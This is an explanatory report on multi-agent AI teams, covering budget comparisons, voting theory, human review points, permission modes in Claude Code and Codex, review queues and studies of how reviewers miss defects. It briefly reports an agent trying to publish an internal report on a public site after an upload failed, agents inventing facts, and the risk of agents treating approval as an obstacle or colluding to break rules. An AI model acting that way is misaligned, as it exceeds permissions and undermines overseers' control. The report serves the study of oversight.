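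Drexler's open agency model relies heavily on people choosing among plans, and one objection is that a choice conveys very little information about what they want. Picking one of *n* equally likely options conveys log₂ *n* bits, and each bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Even picking from four billion proposals, far more than anyone could read, would convey only about 32 bits. A proposal of a few thousand characters contains tens of thousands of bits as stored text, so almost everything in it comes from the model that wrote it.

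Repeated feedback conveys much more information for the same amount of reading. If a person compared the four billion proposals in pairs and picked the better of each, their choices could convey up to two billion bits. With only 32 comparisons, the person would read at most 64 proposals and could convey as much as one choice from four billion. These are upper limits, because a predictable choice conveys almost nothing.

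The objection is right that selection is a poor way to tell a system what to build. The bug-fixing team gets most of that information from the bug reports, the tests and the engineer's instructions. If the engineer picks one of three candidates for each of the 40 bugs, the choices convey at most 63 bits in total. But the value of a choice doesn't depend on how many bits it conveys, and an engineer needs only one bit to refuse a fix that would delete customer records.

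Choosing among candidates doesn't help when they all have the same fault, which is likely when they come from the same model. The engineer then needs to be able to reject them all and explain why, because a written comment such as "keep the old file format" can correct every later attempt.

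## Does a team do better than one agent on the same budget?

A team usually spends more than a single agent, so it can score higher even if teamwork adds nothing. A fair comparison gives both the same budget. On equal budgets, teams do much better than single agents on some tasks and much worse on others. The result seems to depend mainly on whether the work divides into parts that agents can do separately.

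### Why unequal spending misleads

One cheap attempt at each of the 40 bugs fixes about 24. Suppose that attempts succeed independently and that the company has a check that makes no errors. Putting three agents on every bug then fixes about 37 for $180. One agent that tries each bug up to three times, stopping when a fix passes the check, also fixes about 37 but costs about $94. The 13 additional fixes come from the extra attempts, which don't require a team.

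A single agent can also spend extra money on a stronger model or more reasoning before each step, which some providers offer as a higher "effort" setting. Vals AI ran GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on its programming benchmark, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum effort. The teams cost more in all four comparisons, but the scores differed significantly in only one, for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can improve results, but that higher effort is worth considering instead.

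A matched comparison can still mislead if it matches the wrong quantity. Two systems may write the same number of tokens while one reads far more. A low average per agent can also hide a high total, as in the test by Wu and colleagues. That test did not measure whether larger teams wrote better software.

### A matched test on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with their four team structures: independent agents, a lead with helpers, conferring peers and a hybrid. The prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. The nine models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Four benchmarks used all nine models, for 180 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Two more benchmarks used eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.7. These brought the total to 260 combinations.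 Most teams had three agents, plus the lead if there was one.

The table gives the single agent's average success and the relative change with two of the team structures.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Research by a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
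| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In finance, success rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team, a relative gain of 80.8%. In PlanCraft, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Teams of peers that conferred did 9.2% better than a single agent on web research and 5.6% better on office tasks. The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, so knowing only that a system uses a team barely helps predict how well it will do.

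Records of the runs suggest why the results differ so much. In finance, one helper could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered less material. In PlanCraft, one agent could make a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team with a lead assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used tokens on messages about work that hardly needed doing.

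On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most like the bug-fixing example, all four structures did worse than one agent, by 2.1% to 14.9%. But each combination covered only 20 bugs, and a single result could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the smaller losses may be noise.

The budgets were also less equal than they appear. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for both single agents and teams, but their listed settings allow a single agent at most 10 rounds and a lead's three helpers up to 45 in total. Teams with a lead succeeded almost as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had about a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. This mismatch favours the teams, which makes their losses more convincing, but some of their gain in finance may come from the extra tokens.

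### Does a team stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is plausible because a good single agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while the team uses part of its budget to coordinate on every task, including those a single agent would have solved.

The 45% comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. Two of its terms determine whether more agents help. Together they are proportional to:

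0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

*P* is the single agent's success, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero at *P* = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%, and negative above that. This threshold is quite uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

The rule held for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but it has large exceptions. OpenAI's models solved 46.5% of the finance tasks alone, slightly above the 45% threshold, yet solved 79% with a lead agent. On Terminal-Bench, adding a lead agent made results worse even though the average single agent scored well below 45%.

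Results from the same benchmark tend to be correlated, so 260 results from six benchmarks provide less evidence than 260 independent results would. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the term the rule is based on was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). They still call the rule their most robust finding, because the single agent's success remained significant as a separate predictor. But that mainly shows that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

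Three later models gave the rule some support on web research.

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The best single agent gained least from a team. However, the statistical model wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best for all three. Either a lead with helpers or conferring peers did better each time. The model had correctly predicted the best structure 87% of the time on benchmarks and models like those used to fit it. A company would therefore learn more from a small trial on its own tasks than from the statistical model.

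### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues estimate how much each type of team amplifies errors, with a single agent scoring 1. Independent agents score 17.2, conferring peers 7.8, the hybrid 5.1 and a lead with helpers 4.4. These "trace-level" estimates are based on the tokens in the records of each run and measure the extra work that comes from failures of coordination. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

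The "task-level" measure, which divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, is easier to interpret. Teams of independent agents failed 63.0% of the time overall and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues say the ratio for teams is usually between 1.1 and 1.3.

Both measures are better for teams in which something checks the agents' work. The rate at which agents overlooked established facts was 8.3% with a lead, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. But error amplification did not predict success after Kim and colleagues accounted for the other coordination measures, so the trace-level figures are a poor guide to how often a team will be wrong.

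Larger teams also need many more rounds. The total grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, from about 7 for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, each agent has little left to work with once the team has more than three or four members. This limit depends on the model, though, since teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents.

Using a cheap model for some of the agents can hurt results more than the savings justify. On web research, mixed teams under a lead scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. If a team mixes models, the strong one is probably better used for the helpers than for the lead. In all three model families, a weak lead with strong helpers beat a strong lead with weak helpers.

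### When layers of voting amplify a weak signal

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyze a mathematical model in which many agents answer the same yes-or-no question and vote in small groups. Each group's majority becomes one vote in the next layer, until a single verdict remains.

Layers are useful only when there are too many reports for one agent to read. An agent with room for 200,000 tokens can read 400 reports of 500 tokens each. If it can read them all, no arrangement of layers can improve on its best possible decision, because passing the reports through other agents can lose information but can't add any.

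In the theory, an agent's bias measures how far its accuracy is above chance. The bias is 0 if the agent is right half the time and 1 if it is always right, so its accuracy is (1 + bias) / 2. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2. The theory also uses four other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | Group size, the number of votes that each majority combines |
| *ρ* | Shared-error correlation, the chance that a group casts one shared vote instead of independent ones |
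| *γ* | Message fidelity, the share of the bias that survives a message; 0.9 if 5% of votes arrive reversed |
| *β* | How quickly a single agent's bias grows as it gets more computation |

If three independent voters each have a small bias *u*, their majority has a bias of (3*u* − *u*³) / 2, or about 1.5*u*. This is the familiar rise from 60% to 64.8% accuracy. When the group casts one shared vote, the majority adds nothing. Each message then removes part of the bias. For weak signals, one layer therefore multiplies the bias by:

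*gain* = *γ* × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *g*)

Here *g* is the gain from independent votes, which is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. With groups of three and *γ* = 0.9, the gain is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.26 if *ρ* is 0.2, and 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 0.99 if *ρ* is 0.8.

The table applies the full formula to agents that are right 55% of the time.

| Layers | Voting agents | Accuracy at *ρ* = 0.2 | Accuracy at *ρ* = 0.8 |
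|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 56.3% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 57.9% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 81 | 62.3% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86.8% | 54.5% |

A gain above 1 amplifies the signal until accuracy levels off, at about 97% in the example with *ρ* = 0.2. Accuracy can't reach 100% because some votes still arrive reversed. With a gain of 1 or less, every layer makes the verdict slightly worse, and accuracy eventually falls to 50%. Poor messages can lower the gain this far, as shared errors can. Even at *ρ* = 0.2, the gain drops below 1 if more than about one vote in seven arrives reversed.

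Amplifying the signal isn't enough to beat a single agent, which would also improve if it had the whole budget. Tripling the number of voting agents adds a layer and multiplies the bias by 1.26. Tripling a single agent's budget multiplies its bias by 3 to the power *β*. If *β* is 0.1, this is 1.12, and the team improves faster. If *β* is 0.3, it is 1.39, and the single agent does. In general, a team can win only if its own exponent, *s*, is greater than *β*:

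*s* = log(*gain*) / log(*b*)

In the example with a gain of 1.26, *s* is 0.21. Liu and colleagues prove that *s* can't exceed 0.5 with simple majority votes, whatever the group size. So if doubling a single agent's computation increases its bias by more than about 41%, layers of such votes can't match that increase.

The team also needs a minimum budget to make up for the tokens its messages use. With 500-token messages and *s* = 0.21, the theoretical minimum is about 5,600 tokens if *β* is 0.1 and about 80,000 if *β* is 0.2. The minimum is large when the team improves only slightly faster than a single agent.

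The evidence for the theory is synthetic. Liu and colleagues simulated groups of five voters 50,000 times, with errors that followed the theory's assumptions, and the signal grew or faded where the formula predicted. This checks the mathematics but doesn't show that language models behave the same way. Liu and colleagues also cite results from Kim and colleagues, which agree with the theory only in broad terms. The theory covers agents that vote on one question, so it can't explain the gain in finance, where each helper did a different part of the work.

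It does explain why voting among copies of one model tends to gain little. At the correlation of 0.96 reported in *Unanimously Bullish*, a group of three gains only 2% even with perfect messages, and reversing 1% of the votes would cancel that gain.

### The cost of splitting information

When agents divide a task, they often divide the information as well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much this lowers performance. They split the information in each of 32 kinds of puzzle between two copies of the same model, which had to talk to each other to find the answer. They also gave a single copy all the information, and most models could solve the puzzles that way. The "tax" is the single copy's score minus the pair's.

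For all eleven models in the test, working in pairs reduced success most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a route through a grid when each agent sees half of it. The drop was smaller on puzzles about relationships and smallest on assigning items under constraints. The weakest models lost about half their success, while stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost less.

The problem was mostly in the conversation rather than the reasoning. In failed runs, agents more often invented facts that neither had received, or didn't ask for facts they lacked. They also tended to answer before combining the two halves, and to accept a partner's answer without working it out again. Sun and colleagues added to the prompt an instruction against each of these four mistakes, which recovered about 38% of the lost success. The instruction to check the partner's answer seemed to matter most,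 since the other three recovered only about 10% without it.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one did not help the strong model. Pairs of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5 without the weaker partner.

Sun and colleagues did not match the budgets. Each pair could exchange up to 50 messages, while the single agent wrote one answer and could revise it once. The pairs lost despite having much more opportunity to work on the problem. But the experiment forced the agents to split information that would easily have fitted into one context window. A sensible team would avoid that split, though it has less choice when a task is too large for one agent.

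### Searching for vulnerabilities

Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. In the first, a coordinated team of 45 agents chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. In the second, independent agents searched sections of code that Anthropic assigned to them. The table shows the results with Claude Mythos Preview.

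| | Coordinated team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The team found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token as the independent agents. However, the independent agents had to search within the main directories, and roughly half of the team's 266 vulnerabilities were outside them. Counting only those inside, the team found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. Much of the team's advantage probably came from its freedom to search elsewhere, which independent agents could also be given.

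The chart behind these figures counts only sampled tokens, the text that the models wrote. Agents that share a forum also have to read each other's posts, so the comparison may understate the team's total token use. However, the agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, which might help more in a longer search.

The two searches together found 275 vulnerabilities, but only 12 turned up in both. The team missed 9 of the 21 that independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. If missing a vulnerability would do serious harm, it may be worth running both searches.

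Agents can also be organised in ways that fall between one large team and no coordination. In ProgramLab, a test by Lattimer and colleagues, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure scored higher depended on the task, and the difference was as large as 13 points. Both arrangements used ten agents, so the test doesn't show whether either would beat a single agent. The results do suggest that a poor score from one badly organised team is weak evidence against using a team at all.

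### Tasks that suit a team

A team is most likely to help when the parts of a task don't depend on each other. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, compare language-model teams to networks of computers. They report that the benefit of a larger team follows classical laws of distributed computing, and that the structure of the task determines how large it is. The best-known law of this kind is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* workers finish faster by a factor of:

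*speed-up* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*)

Splitting work among agents saves time rather than money. Ten agents finish 6.9 times as fast as one if 95% of the work can run in parallel, but only 1.8 times as fast if half of it can.

Several other features favour a team:

- The material is too long for one context window, so a single agent would have to work from summaries of what it had already read.
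- A single agent often fails, which leaves room for improvement.
- Each agent can finish its part without facts that only another agent has.
- A test or a lead can check each part before it goes into the result.

A task with short steps that must happen in order, like crafting in Minecraft, has almost none of these features.

The 40 bugs suit a team if each agent takes a whole bug. Most of the bugs don't depend on each other, each agent can have all the information about its bug, and the work takes minutes instead of hours. Splitting one bug among several agents is much less promising. The cheap model already fixes 60% of the bugs alone, and on SWE-bench Verified no team structure did better than one agent. The company would probably get more for its money by checking each fix and trying the stronger model on the bugs that remain.

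## Where do people review the work, and how much can they review?

Forty agents can work on the 40 bugs at once, but every fix then goes to one engineer with two hours to spare. The engineer could check the lead's plan, the agents' actions along the way or the finished fixes. Each choice reveals different mistakes and delays the work by a different amount.

### Six places for review

| Point of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can still undo | Delay |
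|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | How the lead means to split the task and spend the money | Everything, since no agent has changed anything yet | One wait before work starts |
| Every action | One command or edit at a time, with little context | The action itself, which hasn't happened yet | A wait at every step |
| Risky actions only | Requests to delete data, spend money or contact outsiders | The action itself, if the rule recognises it as risky | A few waits |
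| Exceptions | A question from an agent or an alarm from a monitor | Anything the agents haven't made permanent | The affected agent waits, and the others can carry on |
| A random sample | A few outputs or records in full | Sampled work, if the check comes before release | None for work outside the sample |
| The final output | The finished change, its tests and an explanation | Changes to a private copy, but not sent emails or data deleted without a backup | One wait at the end, which grows with the queue |

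An early review leaves less to undo but gives the reviewer less to look at. Someone reading the plan might notice that the lead has mistaken a deliberate feature for a bug, but couldn't catch coding errors in fixes that agents haven't written yet. Spending ten minutes on the plan would leave time for 11 ten-minute reviews of fixes instead of 12, which is probably worthwhile because a mistake in the plan can affect all 40 bugs.

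Approving every action would take more time than the engineer has. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents made about 50 tool calls per bug, so 40 bugs would produce about 2,000 approval requests. At five seconds each, the engineer would need almost three hours just to click through them. The agents would also stop whenever the engineer left the desk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a drawback of the original default, which required approval for every file change and command.

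A rule that requires human approval only for risky actions produces far fewer requests, but it works only for dangers that somebody anticipated. An edit that removes a security check can look ordinary and do as much harm as a deletion.

Reviewing only the exceptions takes little of a person's time, provided the agents flag the right decisions. An agent that misunderstands a bug and detects no uncertainty won't flag it. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how one team handled a large backlog. People first reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed a person. They then taught the agents to flag such decisions, and gave them more complex work as their record improved.

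A random sample can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agents are wrong. It is much worse at catching rare errors. If two of the 40 fixes are dangerous, a random sample of 12 misses both 48% of the time.

### Pausing and stopping

A reviewer who finds a problem also needs a way to stop the work. At the consultant level described by Feng and colleagues, a person can pause an agent at a given step, ask for changes to earlier work, and let the agent continue or repeat some steps. Pausing can save a lot of review time. For example, if the first three fixes all misuse the same date function, the engineer can pause the team and correct the instructions before the other agents repeat the mistake.

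In a team, the stop control has to reach every agent, including helpers that other agents started, as well as any programs still running in the background. Stopping only the lead agent could leave ten helpers running. The harness should carry out the stop, as with a hard cap.

Stopping an agent prevents further changes but doesn't reverse earlier ones, and it can leave a job half done. If an agent has moved half of the customer records to a new database, for example, stopping it at once could do more harm than letting it finish. An agent that works in small, reversible steps is safer to stop at any moment.

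### Review features in current products

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes several of these arrangements, which Claude Code offers as settings. In Manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network before the agent takes them. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes, but it normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can also rewrite the plan or send it back. Another mode lets the agent edit files in its working folder without approval, and the user reviews the changes afterwards.

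In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, involve systems it doesn't recognise or seem to follow hostile instructions from something the agent has read. It also reviews messages to other agents before Claude Code delivers them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that if the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

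Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, partly because users were approving almost every request. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can set rules that the second model can't override. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode, and an "ask" rule requires a person's approval even in auto mode. For the bug-fixing team, users could set a deny rule for all changes to the main version of the code and an ask rule for any change to the database.

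OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex, its programming agent. The sandbox determines what the agent can do, such as where it can write, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. Under one policy, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under another, it asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under a third, it never asks.

The user normally answers Codex's requests for approval, but a separate reviewer agent can answer many of them instead. OpenAI says it doesn't leave this to the working agent because that agent's training to complete the task creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. Some requests, such as permission to operate other applications on the user's computer, still go to the user. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it allows network connections to expected destinations and requires approval for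 unfamiliar ones (*running codex safely*).

Activity logs let people investigate afterwards. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that OpenAI keeps detailed records that help explain what Codex did and why. A shared workspace lets people see the work as it happens. At Anthropic, people and agents use the same Slack threads, so a colleague can see what an agent is doing and take over from whoever was supervising it. Neither gives people more time to read, so a log of 2,000 actions is useful mainly when the engineer already knows what to search for.

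### Twelve reviews for 40 fixes

If a proper review takes ten minutes instead of the three available for each, the engineer can review only 12 of the 40 fixes and has to choose which.

Suppose each of the 40 bugs has had one cheap attempt, so about 16 of the fixes are wrong. Suppose also that the bugs fall into three groups, and that the engineer can estimate for each group how often fixes are wrong and what a wrong fix would cost. Fixes to payments are wrong least often because the existing tests cover payments best.

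| Kind of fix | Number | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Expected harm per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and customer data | 8 | 25% | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Ordinary features | 20 | 40% | $500 | $200 |
| Wording and layout | 12 | 50% | $20 | $10 |

The last column multiplies the chance of error by the harm. Releasing all 40 fixes without review would cause $12,120 of expected harm. The next table compares three ways of choosing 12 fixes, assuming that a ten-minute review catches every error.

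| How the engineer chooses | Errors found, on average | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.8 | $3,636 | $8,484 |
| By chance of error | 6.0 | $120 | $12,000 |
| By harm × chance of error | 3.6 | $8,800 | $3,320 |

If the engineer chooses by expected harm, they review all eight payment fixes and four ordinary ones. This finds the fewest errors but prevents more than twice as much harm as choosing at random, so the number of errors found is a poor measure of a reviewer's usefulness. If some reviews take longer, the engineer should rank the fixes by expected harm per minute of review.

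The ranking depends on estimates that may be wrong, especially if the agent that wrote a fix also rates its risk. The engineer could review the top ten fixes on the list and two picked at random from the remaining 30. In this example, that would prevent about $150 less harm on average, but it could reveal that a supposedly safe group of fixes isn't safe.

### Why the queue keeps growing

The 28 unreviewed fixes could wait until the next day, which works if the 40 bugs are a single batch. If the agents produce 40 new fixes every day and the engineer reviews 12, the queue grows by 28 a day. After 20 working days it holds 560 fixes, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait about 47 working days. By then, other changes to the code may have made the fix useless.

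When work arrives faster than people review it, the queue grows by the difference between the two rates, and it keeps growing for as long as that difference lasts. More storage or a better dashboard doesn't change either rate, and more agents make work arrive faster.

Even a reviewer who can just keep up on average will have long queues, because time lost on a quiet day doesn't help on a busy one. In the standard simple model of a queue, arrivals and review times vary at random, and the average time from arrival to finished review is:

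*average time* = 1 / (*capacity* − *arrivals*)

With capacity to review 12 fixes a day, the average time is a sixth of a day when 6 arrive daily, a full day when 11 arrive, and two days when 11.5 arrive. The average grows without limit once arrivals reach 12 a day. The company needs some spare review time to keep the queue short.

A team can help its reviewers keep up with the agents by adding reviewers, making each review faster, letting low-risk fixes through without review, or slowing the agents down. Some teams at Anthropic limit how much work agents do in a day so that people can keep up with it. They also have agents collect their questions and restate the context a person needs, so that the person can answer them in one pass.

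Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for the agents' output. They calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure is more than twice the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every word, but an engineer who read a tenth of this output would still spend a full working week on it.

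Agents also don't show clearly which requests matter most. One engineer in the same study compared them to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports a study in which agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This figure probably overstates the problem because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, it includes time when the person has gone home for the night. The rise in the share of employees' sessions spent managing agents, from 10% to 22%, is harder to dismiss.

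### The Glasswing backlog

Software security has a public example of such a queue. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives companies and security researchers access to its most capable models so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, and tracks the reports in a public ledger.

By November 2 the project had found 37,966 possible flaws. In the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger listed 7,349 of the findings, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the other 5,276, it marked 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not yet marked as fixed, and 193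 had not yet been sent.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 2,096 open reports and 202 fixes in early September. In about two months, the number of open reports more than doubled, while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes.

An earlier queue had formed inside Anthropic. On October 8 it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This shortens Anthropic's queue by shifting the review to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by November 6. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity.

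The ledger is incomplete. It leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. VulnCheck also counted 442 published flaws that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Projects often publish a flaw when they release its fix, so the ledger may be missing some fixes. Slow review is only part of the reason for the backlog, because a maintainer who accepts a report still has to write, test and release a repair. Still, the backlog shows that finding flaws faster achieves little when the later steps don't speed up too.

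### How many agents can one person supervise?

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that a person can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", because nobody can keep track of everything a larger group is doing. Davenport would therefore outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport also argues that having agents monitor one another isn't an adequate substitute for human supervision, since even Google DeepMind researchers who favour it call it an unsolved problem. The figure of ten is an estimate rather than an experimental result.

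The usual argument is that people don't have to follow every agent, because they can set the goals, check the outputs and deal with exceptions. *How Many Can You Manage*, a practitioner's guide, suggests that one person can supervise two or three agents when reviewing every output by hand, and ten or more when automated checks leave only the exceptions to review. Anthropic reports that its engineers have sent agents to handle 500 bug fixes independently.

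The bug-fixing team's numbers give a similar range. An agent that takes 15 minutes per bug produces four fixes an hour, which take 40 minutes to review. An engineer who only reviewed fixes could keep up with one and a half agents. If only one fix in ten needed a person's review, the same engineer could keep up with 15. The limit depends on how much work needs a person's judgement and how long each decision takes. In the Fermat project, one researcher could direct dozens of agents because Lean checked every proof.

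Davenport's argument is stronger when the danger lies in how agents work rather than in what they deliver. Reviewers can't tell from a correct fix whether the agent opened private files while making it, and agents that cooperate in breaking a rule won't report it as an exception. Reviewing outputs therefore can't replace limits on tools or independent monitoring. Mollick used to expect people to design the organisation, but now thinks that agents can learn to organise their own work (*The Dot and the Swarm*, 2026). Managers would then no longer have to assign tasks, but they still wouldn't know whether the agents had stayed within their permissions.

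### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

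An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not list fixing bugs in ordinary business software as high-risk.

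The Act requires more than a person's presence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They say almost the whole burden of oversight currently falls on users, who are told to double-check results but given few means of doing so. Article 14 partly addresses this complaint by requiring the provider to build those means into the system.

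## How well do people catch agents' mistakes?

The engineer's 12 best-chosen reviews prevent $8,800 of expected harm only if each review catches every error. But in several recent experiments, people overseeing an agent missed roughly half of its mistakes, and in one large test, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Nearly all of these experiments paired one person with one agent, so they are only indirect evidence about teams.

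### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each supervise a programming agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

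Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the compulsory checks, so they weren't simply careless. But many of their extra checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

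| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which gave them an answer but not an independent one.

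Skill and time spent were both associated with better results. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect.

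After participants saw, halfway through, how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better, though they checked no more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Seeing a visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 defects involved only six people, so this is weak evidence.

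The 39% catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. For example, an engineer who caught 39% of errors would prevent about $3,500 of harm with those 12 reviews, and one who matched the advanced programmers would prevent about $5,000. A company could measure its own reviewers by slipping a few fixes with known faults into the queue.

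### Editing plans and approving steps

Much oversight happens before there is any output to check. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set controls in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a system for supervising web agents, argues for planning with the agent because effort at the start could save interventions later, and the person may know something about the task that the agent doesn't.

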